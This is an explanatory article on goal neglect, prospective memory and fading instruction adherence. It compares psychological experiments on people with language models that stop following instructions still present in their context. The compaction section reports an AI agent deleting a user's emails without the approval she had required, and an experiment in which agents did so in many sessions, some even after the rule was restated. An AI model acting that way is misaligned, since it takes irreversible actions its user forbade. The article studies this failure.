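# Goal neglect, prospective memory and the fading of instructions in language models

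## What do goal neglect, prospective memory and fading adherence mean?

Goal neglect is disregarding a task rule that one has understood and can still state. Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action at the right later moment without being asked. Both terms come from psychology, which applies them to everyday lapses and the effects of brain injury. Large language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots and software agents, have lapses that look similar. A model can stop following an instruction that is still in the text it works from. AI researchers have begun to describe these lapses in the psychologists' terms, but whether the terms fit depends first on what they cover.

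Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant on such a model, with the instruction to end every reply with the line "Ask our staff before changing a dose." The line appears in the first few replies. Then a customer asks for a comparison of four hay fever remedies, and the line is missing from both the page-long reply and the one after it. When an employee checking the system asks which line should close each reply, the model quotes it word for word.

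The pharmacy example is invented, but *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a real conversation of this kind. The user wants every response to begin with the letter O. The first reply begins with "ok", but the second, on sport and cultural understanding, begins with "Sports", and the third, an advertisement for a paint set, begins with "Introducing".

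### The two human terms

The pharmacy's staff have lapses too. Ana started this week, and the manager has told her to ask every customer about allergies. When there is a queue at the till, she serves eleven people without asking any of them, though she could recite the rule at any point. At noon, the wholesaler calls and asks Ben to tell the pharmacist, when she returns from lunch, that the afternoon delivery will be late. She comes back and they talk about a prescription, but Ben does not mention the delivery. If she asked whether anyone had called, he would tell her at once.

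Ana's lapse is what Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) call goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*. The requirement "slips the subject's mind", although the subject has understood and remembered it. Their experiments linked neglect to novel tasks, weak feedback on errors and several simultaneous requirements. A first week behind a busy counter involves all three. Feedback is weak because customers seldom complain that nobody asked about their allergies. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* adds that people in this state make no attempt to follow the rule, so an assistant who asks about allergies but muddles the answer has made a different mistake. Goal neglect can be disabling after a brain injury, and *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* gives cooking a meal as an example of what becomes difficult.

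Ben's lapse is a failure of prospective memory. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* (Uttl, 2008) describes two components of such a task: becoming aware of the plan at the right time and place, and recollecting what the plan was. Ben still had the message in memory, but the pharmacist's return, which was his cue to act, didn't bring it to mind. A direct question would have tested only his retrospective memory, the recall of past information, because being asked would have prompted him to search for it.

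The two lapses differ in when the requirement applies. Ana's rule applies to the task she is doing, for as long as she does it. Ben's intention was unrelated to his ongoing task, the work that occupied him over lunch, and he had to act on it only once. The boundary is not sharp, though. Uttl separates prospective memory proper, such as remembering to buy groceries on the way home, from vigilance, in which the plan stays in mind throughout, as when an air-traffic controller keeps aircraft apart. He also recognises habitual prospective memory, in which the same act is due every time the cue returns, such as taking an evening pill. The chat assistant's closing line is a standing rule for the present task, like Ana's, but it is also due at a recurring moment, like the pill, so both human terms partly fit it.

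It is debatable how well the term "prospective memory" fits. *Intraindividual Variability in Inhibition and Prospective Memory in Healthy Older Adults* lists three features that distinguish prospective memory from doing two things at once: a delay during which the intention leaves the focus of attention, no explicit prompt to switch tasks, and an action that is needed only occasionally. The closing line has no prompt and is needed only once per reply, but it may not involve that kind of delay, because the instruction stays in the text the model works from.

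AI researchers disagree about what counts as prospective memory. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) treats failures to follow formatting rules, including rules about closing phrases, as prospective memory failures. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) regard that as a test of instruction following and study something closer to Ben's message. For example, a user mentions in passing that a cello is in the trunk, and the conversation moves on. When the user later writes "I've arrived", the model should bring up the cello, though nobody asked for a reminder. This test is more demanding, but in psychology a prospective memory task can also include an explicit instruction. Experimenters routinely tell participants to press a certain key whenever a certain word appears, and the task is prospective because nobody reminds them when it does.

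### Fading adherence

Instruction adherence is whether a model's output does what an instruction in its context requires. Researchers usually report it as the share of outputs that pass a check. Fading adherence is a fall in that share as the output, conversation or workload grows, while the instruction stays in the context. If 95 of 100 first replies included the pharmacy's line but only 70 of 100 tenth replies did, adherence would have faded by 25 percentage points. A single missing line can't show fading, because fading is a change in the share across many outputs.

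This has no settled name. Mittal calls it forgetting, and Hong and colleagues call it "cumulative contextual decay". Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, use "State Integrity Collapse" for the narrower case in which the model can still restate the instruction. "Fading adherence" is a useful term because it describes a measurement without implying anything about memory.

That restraint matters because an omission can have many causes, in people as well as in models. In *Why do we forget?*, Haas, Hering and colleagues (2026) had 102 students record 1,823 intentions for the following day and give a reason for each one they did not carry out. Forgetting accounted for only about 10 to 14% of the unfulfilled intentions. Other reasons included rescheduling, running out of time and losing motivation.

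A model's omission calls for the same caution, because the model may have treated the instruction as a one-off. Zhu and Yuan contrast "Find a Spanish restaurant" with a request to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search, and only the second creates a standing rule. Alternatively, the model may be unable to follow the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told the model to assume yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions helped with short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones, which looks more like failed execution than neglect. A fixed closing line is a cleaner test of neglect, since any current model can write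 it.

### How an instruction can be present and have little effect

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the context window, which is the text the model can read at that moment. In a chat, this usually contains a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The pharmacy's instruction is in the system prompt, so the model can read it in full for every token it writes, whereas Ana heard her rule once and has to remember it.

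Availability does not settle how much the rule counts. Most current models are transformers, in which components called attention heads weight the earlier text. A head computes a score s for each token it can draw on and converts the scores into weights:

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The weights add up to 1, so more weight for one passage means less for the others. If all scores were equal, a 15-token instruction would receive 5% of the weight in a context of 300 tokens and 0.05% in one of 30,000. Real scores are far from equal, and training can teach heads to pick out instructions, so long conversations do not simply erase the system prompt's influence. But an instruction can still lose influence as the context grows, even though its text remains in place.

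Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes, and "context rot", a gradual loss of accuracy in recalling information as the context grows. Context rot alone cannot explain the pharmacy's case, where recall is perfect. However, the employee's question adds a direct cue to the text by mentioning a closing line, and a paragraph on hay fever contains no such cue.

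Some evidence from inside models is consistent with this account. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers could often read a model's next sub-goal from certain attention heads even when the output failed to carry it out. In some cases, doubling those heads' contribution corrected the model's behavior, which fits the idea that the goal was present but too weak to determine the output.

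### Three kinds of fading, and outright loss

Adherence can fade within a single long reply, as when the model follows a rule for three paragraphs and breaks it in the tenth. It can also fade over many turns, as the history grows even though each reply is short, as in the conversation about the letter O. Finally, it can fade under load, when the model has to do harder or additional work in the same reply. Experiments do not always separate these effects. For example, when Mittal added five arithmetic problems to a prompt, the average reply also grew from 538 to 1,150 tokens.

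When software agents use tools over many steps, the tool results fill the context without any new user messages. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an agent that was told to record results in an existing file and leave its column names unchanged. In a long context, the agent never inspected the file and wrote different column names.

All of this assumes that the instruction is still in the context, which is often not the case. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many systems replace the history with a summary or a selection, a process called compaction. From then on, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the model receives only the compacted text. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Summer Yue described asking an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. Her inbox was large enough to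 trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment with 100 sessions. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval. Afterwards, it did so in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the constraint, and the agent made unauthorised deletions in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the other 75. Most of the failures therefore came from losing the constraint. Yet when the user restated it after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, even though the instruction was in its context.

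How often compaction loses instructions depends heavily on the material. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long, mostly unrelated histories, and the summaries retained 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction kept around 81% in real coding sessions, though it dropped instructions about how to work about six times as often as specifications of what to build. In either setting, asking the model directly about the rule (a recall probe) helps to tell loss from fading, because a model whose summary omits the pharmacy's line cannot quote it.

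### Same behaviour or same cause

Suppose Ana skips the allergy question more often when the queue is long, and the model omits its line more often when the question is hard. The model's lapse is then a functional analogue of hers, because similar changes in conditions make both do worse. Mittal uses "functional analog" in this sense. Matching behaviour cannot establish that the lapses have the same cause. Duncan and colleagues attribute goal neglect to a frontal-lobe process that activates task requirements. The model might omit its line more often on hard questions because its attention weights are spread thinly, or because it was trained on texts in which long answers rarely end with a fixed line.

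Attention in a transformer is a set of computed weights, and its name is not evidence that it works like human attention. Mittal hypothesizes that task content crowds out the formatting rule inside the model, but measured only the model's outputs.

The distinction has practical consequences. If people and models share a cause, a human finding gives some reason to expect the same result in models before anyone has run the test. If they share only a pattern, researchers have to check each finding separately. The comparison therefore has to proceed feature by feature:

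| Feature | Question about people | Question about models |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without action | Can people state the rule or intention they failed to act on? | Can the model quote the instruction its output broke? |
| Load | Does a harder ongoing task cause more lapses? | Does harder or additional work lower adherence? |
| Number of rules | Do more task rules make neglect of one likelier? | Do additional instructions lower adherence to each? |
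| Delay | Does a longer wait before the cue cause more lapses? | Does more text between instruction and due moment lower adherence? |
| Cue type | Which events, times or states bring an intention to mind? | Which triggers bring an instruction into effect? |
| Cause | Which mental and brain processes produce the lapse? | Which computations and training effects produce it? |

Delay is the hardest of these ideas to apply to language models. Ben's hour over lunch included both elapsed time and other work. If a model receives the same text, it makes no difference whether the pause lasted a minute or a month, unless something in the context records the date. The only equivalent of a delay is therefore the text between the instruction and the point where the model should act on it.

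## Why do people ignore rules they can recite?

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with frontal lobe damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without raising it. An examiner gave another patient scissors and string and asked him not to cut yet, but he began cutting at once. When the examiner pointed out the mistake, the patient agreed that he was not supposed to cut the string and kept cutting.

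Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, retell both cases as mismatches between what a patient knows and what the patient does. Brenda Milner had reported similar behaviour after frontal damage in 1963. Forgetting cannot explain such behaviour, because the patient states the rule while breaking it. But these observations were occasional and unpredictable, so Baddeley and Duncan developed the letter-monitoring task to produce the mismatch often enough to study, in healthy people as well as patients. It became the standard test of goal neglect.

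### The letter-monitoring task

A trial takes about eight seconds. The words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT appear for one second. After a one-second pause, ten pairs of side-by-side characters flash up one at a time, each for 200 milliseconds with an equal gap before the next. Five pairs are letters and five are digits. The participant reads aloud the letters on the instructed side and ignores the digits. A plus or minus sign then appears in the centre for 200 milliseconds, followed by three more pairs, the last two of which are letters. Plus means watch the right side for the rest of the trial and minus means watch the left, whichever side the participant has been watching.

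Participants seldom have trouble with the first instruction or with ignoring digits, but some neglect the sign. Someone who started on the left should switch to the right after a plus, but a participant who neglects the sign keeps reading from the left. After a minus, left is the correct side, so the same participant is correct by accident. Neglecting the sign completely therefore produces errors on only half of the trials.

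*Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* repeated the 1996 procedure with 66 young adults, with precautions that make it hard to attribute their errors to forgetting the rule. Each participant practiced until they had described the rule for the sign correctly. Slips of paper marked PLUS and MINUS lay on the matching sides of the desk. The experimenter asked for the rule again after each block of 12 trials, and everyone could repeat it. Participants passed a group of four trials if they responded correctly at least once when the sign required a switch and at least once when it didn't. The average participant passed seven of the nine groups, and the lowest score was one.

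Iveson, Tanida and Saito (2016), in *Same task rules, different responses*, checked whether people fail to follow the rule because they miss the sign, which was on the screen for a fifth of a second. They gave 72 students in Kyoto a version of the task with circles and stars in place of letters. Many failed to follow the rule, but all 72 said afterwards that they had seen the sign, and all could state the rule. People can apparently tell when they have missed the sign, since participants reported that they couldn't detect it when Duncan's group made it hard to notice by adding a second task.

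In the 1996 experiments, Duncan and colleagues found neglect to be extremely common after frontal lesions. It also occurred in some healthy people, mostly those with low scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve novel problems. The researchers took this as evidence that fluid intelligence depends largely on the frontal lobes. Some frontal patients have high IQs, however, which seemed to conflict with that claim. Baddeley and Duncan tested three such patients, who scored between 126 and 130 on the Wechsler scale, which averages many varied sub-tests. They scored 30 points lower on average on Cattell's Culture Fair, which consists of novel visual puzzles. The researchers had picked these patients for their high Wechsler scores, which probably exaggerates the gap. Seven other patients, not picked this way, scored 11 points below matched controls.

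Asking people to recite the rule doesn't cure the neglect, since participants do so between blocks and some still ignore it. Duncan (1995), in *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes*, attributed neglect partly to how people select goals when their surroundings prompt them only weakly. A plus sign is a weak prompt because nothing about it suggests the right-hand side. Participants who stay on the wrong side also get no correction from the task, because they still find letters to read out. Towse, Lewis and Knowles (2007), in *When knowledge is not enough*, found that preschool children's neglect varied with how transparent the cue was, and that children could recover from it. A prompt that makes the required action obvious when it is due may therefore reduce neglect more than asking people to recall the rule.

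### Extra instructions that nobody needed

Duncan's group published a series of experiments in 2008 suggesting that people neglect the sign because of the instructions rather than the speed of the task. The experiments tested whether neglect rises and falls with the demands of the moment, as it should if speed were the cause.

Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, describe the feature-match task from that series. Each display showed two digits, usually with a coloured shape around each. If the shapes matched in either colour or form, but not both, participants were to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both or neither, participants were to do nothing.

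One group learned only these rules. A second group also learned and practised what to do with digits that had no shapes around them, which was to add them up and say the total. The experimenter then told them that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment, and none did. Both groups therefore faced the same displays under the same rules, but the second group was much more likely to neglect a rule. Participants who did so typically pressed a key when the shapes matched in both features, as though they had matched in one. Many of them could state the correct rule afterwards.

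*Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* (Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues, 2017) describes another experiment in the series, which used a letter task and a number task in separate blocks. Some participants received the instructions for both tasks at the start, and others received each set just before they needed it. Those who received both sets at the start neglected the plus and minus signs more often. Doubling the characters on the screen from two to four made people read less accurately before the sign appeared, but did not make them more likely to neglect it.

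For Ana, the new assistant at the pharmacy counter, this would mean that the length of her first briefing matters. If the manager explains the alarm, the returns policy and the allergy question together, Ana may be more likely to skip the allergy question, even on a morning with no alarms or returns. How busy the counter is would matter less than one might think.

To explain these results, Duncan's group proposed that people turn instructions into a task model, a mental structure that controls what they do. The model has to hold every rule throughout the task, including rules the person knows are irrelevant for now. Its capacity is limited, so each additional rule competes with the others, and a weakly represented rule can stop influencing behaviour.

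The contrast between instructions and performance may be less clear than the 2008 experiments suggest. Biondo (2017), in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, found signs that making the task itself harder can also increase neglect, if the added difficulty is close to the critical event. Her results were mixed, but it remains possible that the 2008 experiments added difficulty too far from that event.

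### How common neglect is, and in whom

The most useful figures come from *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012), which tested 88 people aged 19 to 65 with Culture Fair IQs from 76 to 139. Each person did two five-rule tasks, one with pictures of animals and one with coloured shapes. They read each rule on a separate screen for 30 seconds and then answered questions until they had every rule right. After that, a new display appeared every 2.3 seconds.

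The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person got fewer than 25% of its trials right, a threshold they call arbitrary. By this standard, neglect occurred in 28% of cases, where a case is one person's performance on one rule. In 65% of the neglect cases, the person stated the rule correctly at the end, so people neglected a rule they could still state in about 18% of all cases. In the other 35% of neglect cases, they may just have forgotten the rule.

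Participants neglected the second rule most, at 42%, and the fifth and last rule least, at 19%. This fits poorly with one explanation of the letter-monitoring results, that people neglect the sign because they learn about it last. However, the rules also differed in content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of order.

The correlation with fluid intelligence was .57. This figure relates Culture Fair IQ to accuracy across all ten rules, and not to the rate of neglect as such. Squaring it gives about .32, which means that differences in IQ account for roughly a third of the variation in accuracy. Other tests of working memory had weaker correlations with IQ:

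| Test | What the participant does | Correlation with Culture Fair IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule tasks | Follows five new rules | .57 |
| Spatial span | Repeats a sequence of touched blocks | .45 |
| Digit span | Repeats a list of digits | .38 |
| Visual short-term memory | Judges whether a dot has changed colour | .36 |
| Operation span | Remembers words while checking sums | .35 |

The gap between the rule tasks and spatial span was small enough to be due to chance. Forgetting did not explain the main result, because the correlation was still .57 when Duncan and colleagues left out every rule that a person could not describe at the end. Age had almost no influence on the correlation.

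Studies of narrower groups have often failed to find this link. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* found no significant correlation with IQ among its young adults, although the data were too weak to rule one out. Participants' ratings of their own inattention in daily life did predict poor scores, explaining a further 12% of the variation after IQ, hyperactivity and impulsivity. IQ did not correlate with neglect among the Kyoto students either, but their IQs averaged about 135, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly everyone scores high.

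Those students also showed goal neglect, however. Some of them answered with the ordinary Japanese words for "circle" and "star", and others with the nonsense words "sari" and "kuno". The task rules were identical, but the nonsense-word group neglected the sign far more. They averaged about 0.3 on a scale where ignoring the sign throughout would score 0.5. Students who pressed keys, another arbitrary set of responses, neglected it equally often, even though they found the rest of the task harder. Iveson and colleagues conclude that learning unfamiliar responses uses up some of the capacity needed for the rules.

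### Extra rules matter most within the same sub-task

If capacity alone explained neglect, it shouldn't matter which part of a task an extra rule belonged to. Bhandari and Duncan tested this with tasks that each combined two unrelated sub-tasks in random order. In one task, some displays showed vehicles and others showed books. For a vehicle, participants touched whichever of two letters was lower case, unless there was a dot beneath it, in which case they touched the dot. For a book, they touched the horizontal one of two bars, unless the letter T appeared below it, in which case they touched both bars. The exceptions applied on a quarter of the trials and were the rules people were likely to neglect.

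Either sub-task could also come in a complex form, which added two rules about where to look. A minus sign at the centre of the screen meant the relevant pictures were on the left, and a plus sign meant they were on the right. On that side, the participant had to find the motorbike and ignore the car. The dot rule did not depend on these rules, so someone who chose the wrong picture could still apply the dot rule correctly to it. This let the researchers score the two kinds of decision separately.

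In the first experiment, 32 people aged 40 to 67 did four such tasks. Adding the rules about where to look made people worse at the exceptions in the same sub-task but had no detectable effect on exceptions in the other. For example, people neglected the dot more when they had more rules about vehicles, but not when they had more rules about books. A second experiment with 48 people gave the same result.

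The most informative comparison uses pooled data from both experiments and keeps the total number of rules constant. When one sub-task was complex and the other simple, people handled 82.8% of the exceptions correctly in the complex one and 92.4% in the simple one. They had received a single set of instructions for both, so the total length of the instructions cannot explain the difference. In the pooled data, the complexity of one sub-task also slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary trials of the other, so Bhandari and Duncan claim only that complexity within the same sub-task matters more than complexity in the other one.

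The effect did not depend on what people had to do at that moment. In half of the blocks, some displays from the complex sub-tasks showed only one picture, so people did not have to choose where to look. Accuracy on the exceptions in the first experiment was 84.0% with these simplified displays and 81.4% with the full ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Having learned the additional rules seems to have been enough to cause the effect. Time pressure was not responsible either. Participants worked at their own pace and had up to 20 seconds for each response, whereas earlier studies had always presented the displays quickly.

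The second experiment tested whether people had kept the sub-tasks apart only because the experimenter explained them one at a time. Half of the participants heard all the rules for vehicles and then all the rules for books. The other half heard the instructions step by step, alternating between vehicles and books. The two groups performed almost identically, although with 24 people in each, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Many participants in the alternating group regrouped the rules by sub-task when they repeated them back. How people grouped the rules apparently depended more on the structure of the task than on the order of the explanation.

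Forgetting explained a substantial share of the failures. For every case in which someone got half or fewer of the exceptions in a sub-task right, Bhandari and Duncan compared the errors with the rules the person stated at the end. Misremembered rules accounted for 9 of 30 such cases in the first experiment and 23 of 48 in the second, or 41% overall. The researchers removed these cases before analysing the effect of added rules, so forgetting cannot explain that effect. Recall was tested only after more than 160 trials, so some people may have come to misremember a rule because they had applied it wrongly for so long.

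Only some of the other failures were neglect in the strict sense of making no attempt to follow the rule. In the first experiment, people treated every exception as an ordinary trial in 11 of the 30 cases. In the second, they did so in only 6 of 48. More often, participants tried to use the rules but combined them incorrectly, either mixing up the symbols that marked ordinary trials and exceptions or responding to an exception in a way that belonged to another sub-task.

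### Neglect sets in within the first few trials

Bhandari and Duncan also traced how the worst failures developed. On the first exception, which came during practice, people responded correctly about 40% of the time and made the error that later became their habit about as often. Over roughly the next ten exceptions, correct responses fell almost to zero, and people came to make the habitual error almost every time. They also became much faster.

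Accuracy was bound to be low in the later trials because the researchers selected people who performed badly. Accuracy in the first trials is more informative. If people had lost the rule while listening to the instructions, as the 2008 account assumed, they would have had no reason to follow it 40% of the time at first. They evidently had some access to it and lost that access as they settled into a routine. However, the analysis includes the cases that forgetting explained, so it may describe two processes at once.

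This would make Ana's first few customers the most important. If she serves them without asking about allergies and nobody objects, skipping the question becomes the way she does the job. A reminder on her first morning should then work better than one in her second week, although no experiment here tested the timing of reminders.

### When an earlier rule gets in the way

A rule often competes with one that the person was following a few minutes earlier, unlike in the feature-match task, where the competing instructions were never in use. Preschool children show this when they sort cards first by one feature, such as colour, and then by another, such as shape. Many can state the new rule but keep sorting by the old one. They do better when the two features are in separate places on the card, which fits the idea that people follow rules more easily when they can keep the rules apart.

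Towse and colleagues linked this behaviour to goal neglect. Preschoolers who neglected a cue late in the task also tended to have trouble with card sorting, while those who neglected the cues at the start tended to have trouble suppressing an obvious response. Similar lapses may therefore have different causes, even in young children.

Adults make related mistakes, known as capture errors, in which a familiar or recent activity displaces the intended one. Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, describe four people who listed words beginning with P for a minute and then had to list animals. Each happened to name an animal beginning with P, and then went back to P words that were not animals. Three had a dementia that affects the frontal lobes, and the fourth was a healthy 70-year-old lawyer.

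The researchers then tried to provoke such errors in 101 healthy people, who repeated short lists aloud under a succession of rules. For example, after saying the digits forwards, they had to switch to saying them backwards. A list such as 2-8-8-2 has the same answer under both rules, and the researchers expected it to revive the old one. People made more mistakes on the next list, at least when the lists had four items, but they rarely gave the answer that the old rule required. Reviving an old rule seems to make healthy people worse at following the new one without making them return to the old one.

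### Limited capacity, poor focus or lapses?

The simplest explanation for these findings is that the task model has limited room. This accounts well for the feature-match experiment and for the results from the Kyoto students who had to learn nonsense words. It does not easily explain the sub-task results, because rules about books should take up as much room as rules about vehicles.

It has also failed a direct test. In 2017, Iveson and colleagues gave 243 younger and older adults the letter-monitoring task with either the usual three instructions or one or two more. In one experiment, the extra instructions were to ignore lower-case letters and anything in red, neither of which ever appeared. In another, lower-case letters did appear, so people had to use the rule. The extra instructions did not increase neglect of the sign in any of the three experiments. The young adults had an average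 IQ of 120 and neglected little in any condition, which left less room for an effect, but that doesn't apply to the older adults, whose average was 97. However, the researchers had planned for an effect as large as the one from 2008, so they could have missed a smaller one.

Their own explanation is that rules do harm when they overlap. In the 2008 experiment with letters and numbers, both sets of instructions were about which side to watch, so they could easily interfere with each other. A rule about lower-case letters doesn't interfere with the rule about the plus sign in that way. This would explain the conflicting results on the letter-monitoring task. It is less convincing for Bhandari and Duncan's vehicle task, where a rule about finding the motorbike made people neglect an unrelated dot.

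Bhandari and Duncan attribute the failure to how people use the rules. At each decision, a person has to recall the relevant rules and stop the others from interfering. They call this period of focus an attentional episode. Rules from the same sub-task are hard to separate because the person always uses them in the same sequence. On this view, neglect begins when someone fails to isolate the relevant rule in the first few trials, and the mistake then becomes routine. That would explain why additional rules matter most within a sub-task, why simplifying the display later doesn't help, and why neglect appears so early.

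The theory doesn't explain every result. In the feature-match task, the unused rule applied to displays without shapes, so people should have been able to set it aside as a separate sub-task. One could reply that both tasks involved comparing or adding digits, which made them hard to separate. The 2017 results are a more serious problem. The rule to ignore lower-case letters belonged to the same task as the rule to follow the sign, so it should have increased neglect, but it didn't. Without an independent way to predict which rules will be hard to separate, the theory can accommodate almost any result after the fact.

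Other psychologists think the rule is in place but sometimes loses its influence. Much of their evidence comes from the Stroop task, in which people must name the ink colour of a printed word without reading the word. Reading is a strong habit, so they have to keep the instruction active. In 2003, Michael Kane and Randall Engle made the word and its ink match on most trials. Reading the word then usually gave the right answer, so little in the task reminded people of the rule. When the two didn't match, such as "red" in green ink, people were more likely to read the word. Ritske De Jong and colleagues had argued in 1999 that this kind of neglect differs from an inability to suppress a habit. How long a person must keep a rule active may also matter.

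Some people in Bhandari and Duncan's experiments made the same error almost every time, which occasional lapses cannot explain. Lapses are a better explanation for the Kyoto students, who followed the sign on some trials and missed it on others. Time pressure can also contribute to neglect in the letter-monitoring task. When Iveson and colleagues shortened the gap between displays from 200 to 160 milliseconds, older adults neglected the sign more, while younger adults were unaffected. Among the older participants in the three earlier experiments, slow reactions predicted neglect, and IQ no longer did once the researchers controlled for speed. A slow person may not manage to apply the rule before the next letters arrive. But slowness can be only part of the explanation, since people who had 20 seconds to respond also neglected rules.

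"Goal neglect" therefore probably covers at least two kinds of failure. People may never turn the instruction into a working routine, or they may follow it at first and later lapse. The timing of errors gives some support to this division. Biondo measured how neglect clustered during two tasks and found that early errors fitted the task-model account better, while later errors looked more like failures to keep watching for the cue, which is also a leading explanation of prospective memory failures.

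Biondo then compared goal neglect with prospective memory directly, but could not clearly establish whether they draw on different abilities. The structure of the task had a more consistent effect than whether it was labelled goal neglect or prospective memory. When people had a lot of practice and the critical event was rare, they made more errors, and more of those errors came late.

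## Why do people fail to carry out intentions later?

Psychologists who study prospective memory create these conditions on purpose by giving participants practised, repetitive work in which the critical event is rare. Everyday intentions are hard to study because many, like Ben's message for the pharmacist, have to be carried out only once. In 1990, Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel published a laboratory task that gives each person several chances to remember, and most experiments since have followed it.

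### The standard task

Participants first practise an ongoing task, often lexical decision, in which they see strings of letters and press one key for words and another for non-words. The experimenter then gives them an intention, such as pressing a third key whenever the word "horse" appears. They spend a few minutes on something unrelated, so that they stop thinking about the intention, and then return to the ongoing task without any reminder of it. Meier and Zimmermann (2015), in *Loads and loads and loads*, used 192 trials of lexical decision, and a target word appeared on four of them.

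The main score is the share of targets to which a person gives the intended response. Researchers also measure how fast people do the ongoing task with and without an intention in mind. People are often slower when they have one, and researchers call this the cost of the intention.

Few of the misses come from forgetting the instruction. All the participants Meier and Zimmermann questioned afterwards could say what they should have done. In *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, Peper, Alakbarova and Ball asked students to look out for four words while counting syllables. The students responded to only 55% of the targets but recognised 99% of them in a two-choice test at the end.

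### Remembering that something is due, and what it is

Participants who notice a target often sit back in their chairs and say something like "oops" or "what am I supposed to do now?" They have remembered that something is due, but not yet what it is. Meier and Zimmermann measured these two parts of remembering separately. Their participants had to hold down the shift key with the left index finger throughout the ongoing task and use the same finger for the intended response. Releasing the shift key showed that a person had remembered that something was due, and pressing the correct key showed that they had remembered what it was.

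Most experiments record only the final response, so researchers estimate the two parts with a multinomial model, which treats each response as the result of several steps, each with its own probability of success. Suppose that on 80% of occasions a person realises that something is due, and that the second step then succeeds 90% of the time. The person responds correctly on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%, of occasions. The first step fails on 20% of all occasions and the second on another 8%, which together make up the 28% that the person misses.

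The score of 0.72 does not reveal which step is the weak one, because 0.9 × 0.8 gives the same result. The model that Rebekah Smith and Ute Bayen introduced in 2004 solves this with false alarms, in which a person gives the intended response to an ordinary word. P is the probability of being prepared for a target, M is the probability of telling targets from other words, and g is the probability of guessing "target" when unsure:

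hits = P × [M + (1 − M) × g]

false alarms = P × (1 − M) × g

Researchers usually set g at 0.1. With P = 0.8 and M = 0.9, the hit rate is 0.728 and the false alarm rate is 0.008. Swapping P and M raises the hit rate only slightly, to 0.738, but more than doubles the false alarm rate, to 0.018.

Zhang, Tang and Liu (2017), in *The Effect of Task Duration on Event-Based Prospective Memory*, fitted this model to data from 223 students who had to press a key when "frog" or "tortoise" appeared during a colour-matching task. Their estimates of M were between 0.96 and 0.99, while those of P were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. The students almost always recognised a target when prepared for one, but they were unprepared more than half the time.

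These figures don't show that the "what" part is always easy. M covers only the ability to tell targets from other words, and the students had only one key to remember. When Meier and Zimmermann required a different key for each successive target, people who had let go of the shift key pressed the correct one only 54% of the time, compared with 97% when the key was always the same.

### Watching for the cue or being reminded by it

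Psychologists disagree about how the first step works. Smith (2003) proposed that it always takes effort. In her theory of preparatory attentional and memory processes, people have to stay ready for the target, which takes some of their limited attention away from the ongoing task. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) describes her main evidence. Participants who had six target words in mind were much slower at lexical decision, and those who slowed down most remembered the intention most often.

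This effortful watching, or monitoring, may have two parts. In 2003, Melissa Guynn distinguished between a state of readiness to remember and checking each item for the target. Researchers have relied on her distinction since, but Valdez and Bugg (2026) point out in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* that nobody had replicated her original findings.

Einstein and McDaniel thought that people could also remember without watching for the cue. According to their multiprocess account, forming an intention links the cue to the action in memory, so seeing the cue can later bring the action to mind, which they call spontaneous retrieval. This should work best with a focal cue, one that the ongoing task already requires people to process. Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories of PM*, give the example of looking for the word "sister"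 during lexical decision, a task in which people judge whether a string of letters is a word. People have to recognise each word anyway, so "sister" is a focal cue. A word beginning with S is a non-focal cue, because the task doesn't require people to examine first letters. People almost always detect more focal cues than non-focal ones, and usually slow down less on the ongoing task.

Focal cues might just be easier to watch for, so that pattern alone doesn't prove that spontaneous retrieval exists. McDaniel and colleagues therefore point to experiments in which people had little reason to watch. In one, the experimenters stressed the ongoing task and presented a single target after more than 500 trials, by which time monitoring had largely stopped. People still responded to a focal target at a high rate, but very rarely to a non-focal one.

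In another experiment, participants knew that their intention applied only to a later part of the session. The researchers showed them the target during an earlier task and sometimes stopped them to ask what they were thinking about. None of the 82 participants mentioned the intention before the first target appeared, but about 40% did just after it. This is good evidence that a cue can bring an intention to mind without monitoring, though it often fails to do so.

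Ben's lapse fits this well. He almost had to recognise the pharmacist to discuss a prescription with her, so her return was close to a focal cue. It could have reminded him, but it was not guaranteed to.

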